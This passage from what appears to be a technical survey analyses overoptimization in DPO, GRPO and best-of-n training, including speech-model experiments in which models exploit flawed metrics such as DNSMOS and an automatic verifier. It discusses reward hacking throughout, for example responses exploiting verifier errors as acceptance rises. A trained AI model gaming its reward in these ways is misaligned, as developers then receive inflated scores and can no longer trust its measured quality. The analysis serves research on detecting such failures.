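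$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 0.08$$

With more extreme outputs, the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the high scores come from metric errors, quality stays where it was, because the policy has hardly changed. Measured by ranks, this policy gains almost nothing, since moving 1% of outputs from the middle of the ranking to the top raises the average quantile by only 0.005.

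Another advantage of DPO on a fixed dataset is that it never queries the metric on new outputs. GRPO scores new samples at every step, so if the model produces something the metric overrates, training reinforces it. With a fixed dataset, the metric can overrate only outputs that have already been sampled.

Ranking can reduce the harm from overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a glitch that gives it a score of about 10 despite average quality. For all other outputs, the score equals the quality, which follows a standard normal distribution. Best-of-9 sampling, which uses only the ranks of the scores, has a KL divergence of 1.3. In this example, it returns a glitched output 0.9% of the time and raises average quality by about 1.5. The policy that maximises the average score at the same KL divergence produces glitched outputs 25% of the time and raises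 average quality by only 0.45.

### Best-of-n sampling overoptimizes without score gaps

In the same example, the harm returns as the number of samples grows. Picking the top-ranked of 100 samples returns a glitched output 9.5% of the time and raises average quality by 2.3. With 1,000 samples, the pick is glitched 63% of the time and the gain in quality falls to 1.2. With 5,000, it is glitched 99% of the time and the gain almost disappears. Ranking doesn't prevent this because a glitched output ranks first in any set of ordinary outputs, whether it scores 10 or 10,000.

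Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in practice. The 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for their annotators defined true reward, and best-of-n sampling used smaller proxies trained on its labels. As $n$ grew, true reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curve fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\,d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{fit}}$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta_{\text{fit}})$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000 samples.

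Best-of-n picks the top-scoring output regardless of its margin and can still overoptimize, so removing score gaps cannot prevent overoptimization by itself. Independent, normally distributed errors in the score slow the improvement in quality without reversing it, so they cannot explain why quality declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, for which a high score no longer indicates quality.

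Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, the average quality of these outputs falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. Ranking doesn't change which outputs make up the top 1% or the top 0.01%, because that depends only on the order of the scores. Ranking can stop a heavy tail from making the KL penalty ineffective, but strong enough selection still picks outputs for their errors.

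The heavy-tail argument for ranking also applies only to metrics that can give extremely good scores, and some metrics cannot. Unit tests return 0 or 1, and word error rate cannot go below 0. Extra words in a transcript can push the rate far above 1, but a high rate is a bad score. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails.

Overoptimization can still be severe when the metric is bounded. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model on whether an automatic verifier accepts its responses. The verifier gives only two possible scores, so ranking responses by score would lose no information. Even before training, 56% of the responses that the verifier accepted exploited its errors. During training, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs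 followed this pattern.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO always gives the higher-scoring of two outputs in a group the larger advantage, regardless of how they compare on qualities the score misses. Replacing scores with ranks does not fix this, because ranks preserve the order of the scores.

### Overoptimization with DPO, IPO and SLiC

Best-of-n scores every new output with the metric, so it cannot test whether a fixed dataset protects the model. In the founding study of this question, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss for a pair with implicit margin $m$ is $\max(0,1-m)$, so it stops increasing the margin once $m$ reaches 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries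 with those in the dataset.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak regularisation, models did best after seeing only 25% of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, as its finite target margin would suggest, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

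Gao and colleagues fitted the curve $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_{\text{fit}}\log d)$ to results from reinforcement learning. The same curve also fitted the offline results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the shape of the trade-off but did not remove the overoptimization, so the models were not only learning to write longer summaries.

The results of this study show that a model can get worse under offline training even when the loss uses no score gaps and training never queries a scorer. They cannot show how errors in an automatic metric affect DPO, because people supplied the preference labels.

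### Probability moves to outputs outside the data

DPO, IPO and SLiC constrain only the difference between two log-ratios. Training can satisfy them by raising the chosen output's probability, or by lowering both probabilities as long as the rejected output's falls faster. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other outputs, which the labels contain no information about.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and two contradictory labels. The first response beats the second in one label and loses to it in the other. With a uniform reference policy, the DPO loss is lowest when these two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third response, which never appears in the data.

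The problem can occur even when the labels are consistent. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, A always beat C, yet IPO's loss could be zero whatever probability B had. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under all three losses, both sequences lost probability and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial amount.

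Later work uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen output's probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes it as benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. It can also be severe, even with a single prompt and single-token responses. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens with the largest gains in probability were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one.

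*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses drop sharply on test data after DPO, and identifies similarity between the two as an important cause. Candidates sampled from one model for one prompt are often similar. Huang and Goyal find that pairs work better when the two outputs differ in little besides their scores. Such similarity makes the training signal clearer, but it may also make the chosen response's probability more likely to fall.

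The chosen outputs can become less likely during training without the model getting worse. Developers often start DPO from a model that has already learned to imitate those outputs, so almost any change to it makes them less likely on average. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as the chosen outputs lost probability, and declined only when that probability fell further.

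Displacement weakens the argument that a fixed dataset is safer, because it shifts probability to outputs that the metric has never scored and so cannot have overrated. An online method would score these outputs, and even a mediocre metric would usually give gibberish a low score. Training without new queries gives the model fewer chances to exploit the metric's errors, but it also excludes new scores that could correct the model.

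### How much improvement the comparisons can support

More comparisons should let training go further before it does harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality across responses, and $p$ is the probability that a response in the dataset suits a given prompt. The best of $N$ normally distributed values is roughly $\sigma_q\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With a KL budget of $K$, a policy can select from about $e^K$ responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The smaller of these two numbers, $e^K$ and $2pM$, limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference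 policy cannot increase the gain and may lead to overoptimization.

The same limit holds for deterministic labels and for labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities. Aouad and colleagues also show that suitable comparisons can produce gains of the same order in both cases. Picking the best response requires only the ranking, so in this model, discarding the score gaps does not change how fast the gain grows.

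The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. This model ranked up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. The measured outcome was the largest gain in true reward that each proxy achieved through best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

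Aouad and colleagues then sampled the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The relationship still held, though the fit was slightly worse, at about 95% for the smallest proxy. Such changes are most common in near-ties and do not favour any feature, so the test provides little evidence about a shared bias.

The 70-billion-parameter model both labelled the data and defined true quality, so its comparisons had no errors except the random changes. In a metric pipeline, if the metric is flawed, a proxy trained with a larger $M$ reproduces it more accurately, including its mistakes. The evidence is also limited because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with DPO or any other method. They tested best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights sampled responses in proportion to $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, and the two gave similar results.

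### Direct comparisons of rankings and scores

An ideal experiment would use the same flawed metric to train one model with DPO and another with a score-based method, then have an independent judge assess both. Recent comparisons come close to this design, but each leaves some doubt about what caused its results.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the judge's labels beat its starting point 70.5% of the time. They also trained a second reward model on those labels. Online reinforcement learning on the second model's scores gave a win rate of only 57.3%, and those scores kept rising while the judge's fell. Online training on the judge's own scores gave the highest win rate, about 78%.

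Training on a fixed dataset worked better than online training when the online scorer was flawed, and worse when the scorer was exact. But DPO had correct labels in both comparisons. If a pipeline ranked with the flawed scorer, that scorer's errors would end up in DPO's labels too.

Ono and colleagues saw a larger difference. They compared DPO with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to judge its summaries against human ones. The win rate started at 15.7%. With Dr.GRPO it peaked at 55.8% but ended at 21.0%, while with DPO it peaked at 52.3% and ended at 49.2%.

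DPO kept nearly all its improvement, as we would expect if ranking dampens overoptimization, but its labels may also explain the difference. If the labels came from the judge, DPO's training data would not have contained the errors of the proxy that Dr.GRPO was optimizing. Dr.GRPO also did not always collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, it raised the win rate from 35.6% to 89.9%.

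*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO and GRPO using the same reward models. DPO did 11.53% better on average on the benchmark closest to its training data, while GRPO did up to 2.42% better on a different benchmark. Perhaps DPO fits its data more closely and generalises less well. Neither benchmark directly measures exploitation of the reward model, so the result does not show which method is more prone to it.

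DPO differs from GRPO in using ranks and a fixed dataset. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds only the ranks to GRPO. It keeps the online sampling but replaces the normalised scores with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best output to −2 for the worst. The reward model's scores and the KL divergence both rose faster than with ordinary GRPO.

Part of this comes from the chosen range. For a group of $G$ outputs, the variance of the rank values relative to normalised scores is

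$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.7 for the groups of eight in the experiments. A narrower range would make the updates smaller. Language-model judges preferred the rank-trained model's outputs at most stages of training, so the faster pursuit of the metric caused no visible harm. But ranks did not make training gentler.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the best evidence that ranking can reduce overoptimization in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained an image generator with GRPO on a model's quality scores, the scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With another scorer, the colours became oversaturated. They replaced the scores with win rates, where each image's reward is the share of other images in its group that it beats. Their main method uses a separate model to compare pairs of images directly and pick the winners. In an ablation, they computed win rates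 from the original scorer's scores instead, and this also reduced the darkening.

They attribute the original failure to near-ties. If all the images in a group score almost the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates. This explanation is incomplete, because win rates can also spread near-tied images from 0 to 1, and GRPO then normalises the win rates too. Win rates also cap outliers, which may matter more. Either way, the experiment shows that ranks help in online training, but it does not test DPO.

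### Iterated DPO queries the metric again

Many developers run DPO in rounds. After each round, they sample new outputs from the trained model, rank them with the same metric and train again, usually with the latest model as the new reference policy. A fixed dataset therefore protects against overoptimization for only one round. When the reference changes, the KL constraint keeps the policy close to the latest model, which may already have drifted from the original.

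The glitch example shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose each round trains the model to reproduce the best of 16 samples from the previous model. Two rounds then amount to best-of-256 sampling from the original model, and three rounds to best-of-4,096:

| Round | Glitched outputs | Gain in average quality | Average score | Win rate over previous model, by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 94% |
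| 2 | 23% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 94% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.06 | 9.9 | 94% |

In practice, DPO does not reproduce best-of-16 sampling exactly, and a developer might notice the glitch after the second round. But a rare glitch that looks harmless in the first dataset can dominate the third.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes a similar argument about the reference policy. If noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the next round starts from that distorted model, and the errors can build up. A cautious first round may not solve this, since *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking when online training follows.

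Gao and colleagues predict that iteration will reduce overoptimization if each round trains a new reward model on fresh human feedback. Under their assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta_{\text{fit}}\,d\log k$ to the final true reward. A pipeline that reuses one fixed metric gets no fresh feedback, so this prediction does not apply to it.

Experiments so far have not consistently found overoptimization. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of training with a method related to DPO, both offline and online, and performance improved in every round. The best model won 93.8% of comparisons with the starting model. But the reward model used in training also judged these comparisons, so they could not have shown whether the trained model was exploiting it.

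*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that scores on outside tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed largely stable after iterated DPO with a single reward model. This is reassuring about general abilities, but a model could keep its knowledge and still learn to write in a style that the reward model overrates. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), studies that repeatedly collect new preferences for DPO have mostly looked at how efficiently it uses samples.

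### Dampening and masking

Ranking reduces overoptimization if the model degrades less at the same KL divergence. If the model degrades just as much but the developer has no metric curve that could give a warning, ranking has only hidden the problem. The same pipeline can reduce some overoptimization and hide the rest.

Overoptimization is harder to notice with DPO than with GRPO because the two methods record different quantities. GRPO needs the metric's score for new outputs at every step, so a developer can plot the average and read the highest-scoring outputs. DPO training normally records the loss, the implicit margins and the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor this share was strongly related to win rate.

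In the glitch example, the average score reaches 4.4 after the second round. Ordinary outputs almost never score above 4, so a developer who plotted the scores could see that something was wrong. But the win rate over the previous model stays at 94% in every round, because a win by 8 points counts the same as a win by 0.1.

However, a metric curve is only a weak safeguard. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, the proxy's reward kept rising while the judge's collapsed, and in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* acceptance rose to almost 100%. Without a second measure of quality, either curve would look like success. The curve is most useful when the developer knows which scores are plausible, or when someone inspects the outputs after a sudden jump.

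It is harder to establish that ranking dampens overoptimization, partly because which method appears safer can depend on whether they are compared by KL divergence or by proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. When they plotted true reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

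A fair test of DPO against GRPO would compare independently judged quality both at equal KL divergence and at equal metric score. None of the direct comparisons above does this using the same flawed metric for both methods, so the evidence that DPO dampens overoptimization is suggestive at best. Masking is easier to fix because the metric is automatic. A developer can score fresh outputs from every DPO checkpoint with little effort and recover the missing curve.

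## Speech experiments that change the ranking metric

With their voice-extraction model, Peng and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters. They ranked the same 16 candidates per recording in three ways and trained a separate model on each ranking. All the models process audio in chunks of 560 milliseconds, so that they can run during a live call. The three metrics were:

- DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts how highly listeners would rate the audio. It uses neither a transcript nor a clean recording.
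- Word error rate is again based on Whisper's transcripts.
- WavLM similarity compares a candidate with a clean recording of the target speaker. WavLM is a network trained on a large amount of natural speech, and the metric measures how closely its internal representations of the two recordings match.

Each preference pair consisted of the best and worst candidates under one metric. All three sets of pairs went through the same DPO recipe, with five values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and three checkpoints per value, so every metric has 15 results. Training changed only the parts of the model that choose speech tokens, not the parts that turn those tokens into sound.

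| Ranking metric | $\beta$ | Checkpoint | Predicted quality (DNSMOS) | Word error rate | WavLM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed recording | – | – | 2.653 | 0.580 | 0.847 |
| Before DPO | – | – | 3.121 | 0.129 | 0.961 |
| DNSMOS | 0.9 | first | 3.257 | 0.161 | 0.953 |
| DNSMOS | 0.9 | third | 3.222 | 0.316 | 0.924 |
| DNSMOS | 0.3 | first | 2.918 | 0.381 | 0.907 |
| DNSMOS | 0.3 | third | 1.423 | 0.813 | 0.771 |
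| Word error rate | 0.9 | first | 3.126 | 0.137 | 0.964 |
| Word error rate | 0.9 | third | 3.110 | 0.131 | 0.966 |
| WavLM | 0.9 | first | 3.122 | 0.123 | 0.965 |
| WavLM | 0.9 | third | 3.114 | 0.138 | 0.965 |

The main text gives two values, 0.161 and 0.169, for the error rate at the first DNSMOS checkpoint with $\beta=0.9$. The appendix gives 0.1608, and its other scores for that checkpoint match the main text, so 0.161 is probably right.

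### A rising score and a collapsing score

Ranking by DNSMOS with $\beta=0.9$ led to a typical case of overoptimization. Predicted quality rose from 3.121 to 3.257, but the word error rate also rose, from 0.129 to 0.161. By the third checkpoint the error rate was 0.316, yet predicted quality was still higher than before training, so a developer who checked only DNSMOS would have kept the new model.

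With $\beta=0.3$, predicted quality also fell, reaching 1.423 at the third checkpoint, where the error rate was 0.813. By both measures, the model's output was worse than the unprocessed recording, in which two people talk at once.

Peng and colleagues call this catastrophic reward hacking, but a model that exploits a metric should score well on it, and this one scored far worse than before. DPO more likely moved probability to outputs that were neither chosen nor rejected, which its loss permits. Peng and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of the chosen outputs changed, so their results can't confirm this.

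The two failures need different checks. Scoring fresh outputs with DNSMOS would reveal the collapse at $\beta=0.3$, but it would make the model trained at $\beta=0.9$ look like an improvement. Detecting the failure at $\beta=0.9$ requires a second measure, such as word error rate. Of the 15 results with DNSMOS ranking, six had higher predicted quality than the starting model and nine had lower, but all 15 had a higher word error rate.

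The largest $\beta$ slowed the damage, but the error rate still nearly doubled between the first and third checkpoints. A smaller $\beta$ should allow more drift, yet predicted quality at the third checkpoint was much higher with $\beta=0.1$ (2.688) than with $\beta=0.3$ (1.423). Peng and colleagues report one result per setting, so some of these differences may be chance.

### Why consonants disappeared

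To pronounce a "p", "t" or "k", a speaker blocks the air and releases it in a short burst of noise. An "s" or "f" is a longer stretch of noise. According to Peng and colleagues, DNSMOS scores these sounds as distortion, so a candidate with softened consonants can score higher than one with clear consonants. Words such as "cap" and "cat" then become hard to tell apart, and the error rate rises.

DPO easily learns systematic errors like this one, because weakening consonants everywhere lowers the loss on many pairs. The consonants could weaken even though the parts that produce the sound were frozen, because the trained parts choose the tokens that determine the sounds.

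The direct evidence is a spectrogram of one utterance, which plots the energy at each frequency over time. The DNSMOS-trained model's spectrogram has gaps at middle and high frequencies where the consonants should be, and much weaker energy below 512 Hz, a range that includes the fundamental pitch of the voice. The WavLM-trained model's spectrogram looks close to that of the clean recording. Peng and colleagues did not remove consonants from good recordings and rescore them, which would test more directly whether removing consonants raises the DNSMOS score.

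### Ranking by error rate or by similarity to clean speech

Ranking by word error rate did not reduce word error rate. The 15 results ranged from 0.131 to 0.160, compared with 0.129 before training. This is surprising because Whisper both ranked the candidates and measured the result.

Peng and colleagues argue that transcription accuracy is too narrow a signal because it does not measure how natural speech sounds. That could explain why predicted quality fell slightly, but not why the error rate stayed the same. Ties may have contributed, because word error rate counts whole words and several of the 16 candidates could often have had the same score. The paper does not describe how the pipeline chose between them. Other recipes, including JoyVoice's, have lowered error rates by ranking on them, so this failure does not rule out the approach.

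Ranking by WavLM similarity gave the best result, an error rate of 0.123 at the first checkpoint with $\beta=0.9$. DPO lowered the error rate by 4.7%, from 0.129 to 0.123. The headline improvement of 10.9% also includes an earlier change to the model's architecture. The 0.123 result was the only one of the 15 WavLM results clearly below 0.129, and the error rate had risen to 0.138 by the third checkpoint. Peng and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not say whether they chose this setting on separate data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

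The DNSMOS score for the speech signal alone fell from 3.541 to 3.491, although the paper describes the result as an improvement without any sacrifice. A better background-noise score offset this drop, so overall predicted quality stayed almost the same, at 3.122. Speaker similarity rose slightly.

They attribute WavLM's success to its representations, which capture both the sounds of speech and the speaker's identity. WavLM similarity also compares the audio with a clean recording of the target speaker, while DNSMOS scores the audio alone. A candidate without consonants no longer resembles the clean recording, so almost any sensible comparison of the two might penalise it. Testing a simpler metric that also uses the clean recording would help separate the two explanations.

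No one listened to the outputs in a controlled test, so the finding that DNSMOS training damaged speech depends on Whisper's transcripts and the spectrogram. The increase in error rate from 0.129 to 0.316 is hard to dismiss as a recogniser's mistake, but the small differences between the other models may be inaudible.

### A listening test for DNSMOS training

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did run a listening test on a model that removes noise from recordings, in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*. They trained the model with an online method closely related to GRPO rather than with DPO. One version used DNSMOS as its reward, one used word error rate and one used UTMOS. A fourth used the sum of all three, with word error rate subtracted from 1 so that higher is better.

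Twenty-one people compared these versions and the untrained model in pairs. Berdoz and colleagues converted the choices to Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry model on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

| Reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All three metrics | 1571 |
| Word error rate | 1541 |
| UTMOS | 1494 |
| No training | 1476 |
| DNSMOS | 1335 |

The DNSMOS version came last, 141 points behind the untrained model, a gap at which it would win about 31% of comparisons between the two. This supports the view that people also dislike what DNSMOS training does to speech. It also suggests that combining metrics helps, perhaps because damage that raises one score often lowers another.

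The ratings come from only about 210 comparisons across ten pairs of models, with each person hearing ten samples. The DNSMOS version's direct win rate against the untrained model is 37% in the text and 33.3% in the table. The version trained on word error rate beat the untrained model in only 40% of direct comparisons, although its overall rating was higher. The order of the middle three versions is therefore uncertain.

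### Training on transcripts or on human choices

Reducing transcription errors can also make speech sound worse. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied prosody (the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech), which a transcript barely records. They trained Llasa-1B, an open text-to-speech model, on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then adapted it to the voice of one call-centre worker.

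They improved this model in two ways. The first was GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts. Its reward combined character error rate with the negative log-likelihood of the correct text, which measures how confidently a recogniser would produce that text. The second was DPO on pairs that people had labelled for natural prosody. It ran for three rounds, each with 200 new pairs and the previous round's model as the reference policy.

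| Model | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The GRPO model had the lowest error rate but also the lowest rating. Its rating was 396 points below the starting model's, which means that listeners would prefer it to the starting model only about 9% of the time. Its pitch varied less, and Shin and colleagues describe the result as close to monotone. The reward did not encourage the model to keep its intonation, and a flatter voice may have been easier to transcribe.

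Adding speaker similarity to the reward caused a different problem. The model often spoke the whole text and then failed to stop, which raised its error rate to 42.63%. Listeners still rated it above the ordinary GRPO model. They were judging which sample had more natural pitch and flow, so the ratings are weak evidence of which system they would choose for accuracy.

The ratings come from 596 votes by 27 people on samples from a test set of 50 utterances. If the votes were divided evenly, each of the nine rated systems took part in about 130 comparisons, which gives a standard error of roughly 30 points. The GRPO model's drop is far too large to be chance, but the second DPO round's gain of 40 points could be. The models from the first and third rounds were rated below the starting model, although Shin and colleagues describe the first round's rating of 1097 as a rise.

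Shin and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the reward, not the optimiser. Their experiment can't separate the two, because GRPO used automatic scores while DPO used human choices. The amount of training also differed enormously. A better test would train DPO on pairs ranked by the same transcription measures. If that model also became monotone, the metric would be the likely cause, but if it kept its intonation, the algorithm or the amount of training would be the more likely cause.

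*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) found a similar failure with a learned reward. Its reward model learned from experts who spoke slowly to older listeners. Training with GRPO then produced speech with too many pauses and stretched-out sounds. The reward model scored this speech at about 3.5 and 3.7 on average, compared with 2.7 for real speech, but older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the study.

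However, a transcription reward does not always make speech less natural. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with almost the same reward as Shin and colleagues, including the same weights for the two measures. Ten native speakers per language rated the naturalness of CosyVoice2, another text-to-speech model, before and after training. Its average rating in English rose from 4.22 to 4.43 on a five-point scale, and ratings also rose significantly in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

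Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 sentences, compared with 1.6 million prompts for the monotone model. Perhaps a little training on transcripts removes slurred and skipped words, which listeners like, but much more starts to remove intonation. The choice of model may matter too. Liu and colleagues also trained Llasa-1B, and its error rate fell sharply in both languages they tested, but listeners heard no significant gain in naturalness.

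### DPO on metric-made pairs, with listeners

Chary and Arjona Ramírez (2025) come close to the missing comparison in *LatinX*. They trained a text-to-speech model for English and five Romance languages with DPO on synthetic preferences. The model generated five spoken versions of each text. They paired two versions only if one had both a lower word error rate and a higher speaker similarity than the other, and they discarded pairs in which either version had an error rate above 20% or a similarity below 0.5.

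The metrics improved and the listeners' ratings did not. These averages cover the five languages other than Romanian:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 14.58% | 8.95% |
| Speaker similarity, by metric | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Speaker similarity, by listeners (out of 5) | 3.63 ± 0.08 | 3.54 ± 0.08 |
| Naturalness, by listeners (out of 5) | 3.41 ± 0.08 | 3.35 ± 0.08 |

The study had 306 listeners, far more than the tests above. Both declines are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that DPO did not change how natural or similar the voices sounded. There was no collapse like the monotone one, but the listeners' ratings did not show the gain in similarity that the metric measured. Listeners did not rate how easily they could understand the words, so the lower error rate may be a benefit.

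In *AlignDPO* (2026), by contrast, 15 listeners compared a model trained on metric-ranked pairs with its starting model. They preferred the trained model in 54.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 28.2%, and had no preference in the rest. The training also included a term for aligning speech with text. Listeners preferred this model to a version trained with DPO alone by 46.0% to 33.6%, so part of its advantage came from the added term. The listeners heard only utterances in which neither system had added or dropped words.

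Neither study includes a version trained on human pairs, so they cannot show how much less natural Shin and colleagues' speech would have sounded if they had used a metric. They do show that DPO on metric-made pairs doesn't necessarily ruin speech. The outcome depends on the metric, and probably on how long training lasts.

*Align2Speak* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite comparison, keeping the metrics fixed and changing the algorithm. It compares DPO with GRPO on an English text-to-speech model, using character error rate and speaker similarity for both. DPO lowered the error rate from 2.68% to 0.89%, and GRPO to 0.56%. Speaker similarity rose from 0.637 to 0.667 with DPO and to 0.759 with GRPO. Predicted naturalness was almost equal, at 4.40 and 4.39.

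GRPO therefore improved the metrics more, as expected from a method that scores new outputs throughout training. Without a listening test, it is unclear whether the larger gain in similarity was audible or whether GRPO had begun to exploit the metric.

### Damage from longer training

Mistral stopped training *Voxtral TTS* after one pass because of a robotic voice, which appeared despite two precautions: a very low learning rate and continued ordinary training on high-quality speech alongside DPO.

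Mistral gives no measurements for the longer runs, so it is unclear whether the metrics kept improving as the voice became robotic or got worse too. The voice may have become robotic because the metrics gave flat delivery higher scores, or because the model was repeatedly trained on its own output. Mistral ran blind listening tests, but these compared the finished model with competitors' systems, not with the version before DPO.

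*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, describes a similar limit in SpeechAlign, an earlier project that ran DPO in rounds. SpeechAlign's results improved through the third round and declined in the fourth. The review also finds that audio papers seldom mention reward hacking explicitly.

### Expert speech as the chosen output

A pipeline can avoid ranking candidates by always marking an expert's speech as chosen and the model's own speech as rejected. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this by training two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The expert speech came either from recordings of people reading aloud or from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger speech model.

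They compared two training routes. The direct route used complete expert recordings for two passes. The bridge route began with mixed examples, in which the expert's speech supplied the first part and the student generated the rest, and then moved to complete expert recordings with newly generated rejected outputs. These are the word error rates with DPO and $\beta=0.1$:

| Student | Expert speech | Before DPO | Direct | Bridge |
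|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.26% |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 4.27% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 9.50% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.01% |

Human recordings made both students worse on the direct route, while synthetic speech made both better. One reason may be that a student can learn from a recording only after converting the recording into its own speech tokens. For CosyVoice, this conversion removed most of the human recordings' advantage in intelligibility, while the error rate of the Qwen3-TTS speech rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%.

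Training chat models went badly when an output's source predicted its label. That pattern does not hold in every case, because the direct route still produced gains with Qwen3-TTS, where the source always predicted the label.

The bridge route limited the damage from human recordings, but with CosyVoice and Qwen3-TTS it turned an improvement into a slight decline. Its result for GPT-SoVITS with human recordings may be a reporting error. With DPO and two other losses, the reported error rate, speaker similarity and predicted quality all match the untrained model's to the last digit, although the same trained models score differently from it on a second test set.

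The choice of loss mattered most when $\beta$ was small. With CosyVoice and human recordings, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's error rate from 4.59% to 29.78%. The error rates for APO-zero and NCA, two losses that treat the chosen and rejected outputs separately, stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both values. Unlike DPO, these losses directly reward the model for making the chosen output more likely, and the chosen output's probability rose in these runs.

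A drop in the probability of the expert's speech was not a reliable sign of harm. Direct DPO lowered that probability with both kinds of expert, but CosyVoice's error rate rose when the expert speech was human recordings and fell when it came from Qwen3-TTS.

Vu and colleagues measured speech quality with NISQA, another network that predicts listeners' ratings, and ran no listening test. One CosyVoice model, trained with a weighted version of DPO and $\beta=0.01$, had a word error rate of 25.6%, but its speech averaged 4.161 on NISQA, slightly above the 4.151 for the human recordings.

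## Why automatic evaluation can miss the damage

In the speech experiments, a second measure often exposed damage that the ranking metric had missed. A second measure can do this only if it does not share the ranking metric's errors. Researchers have studied shared errors most closely in machine translation, where many metrics exist and people regularly rate the same translations.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. Normally, a metric $M$ scores a model's translation $h(x)$ of a source text $x$, often against a human reference translation $r$:

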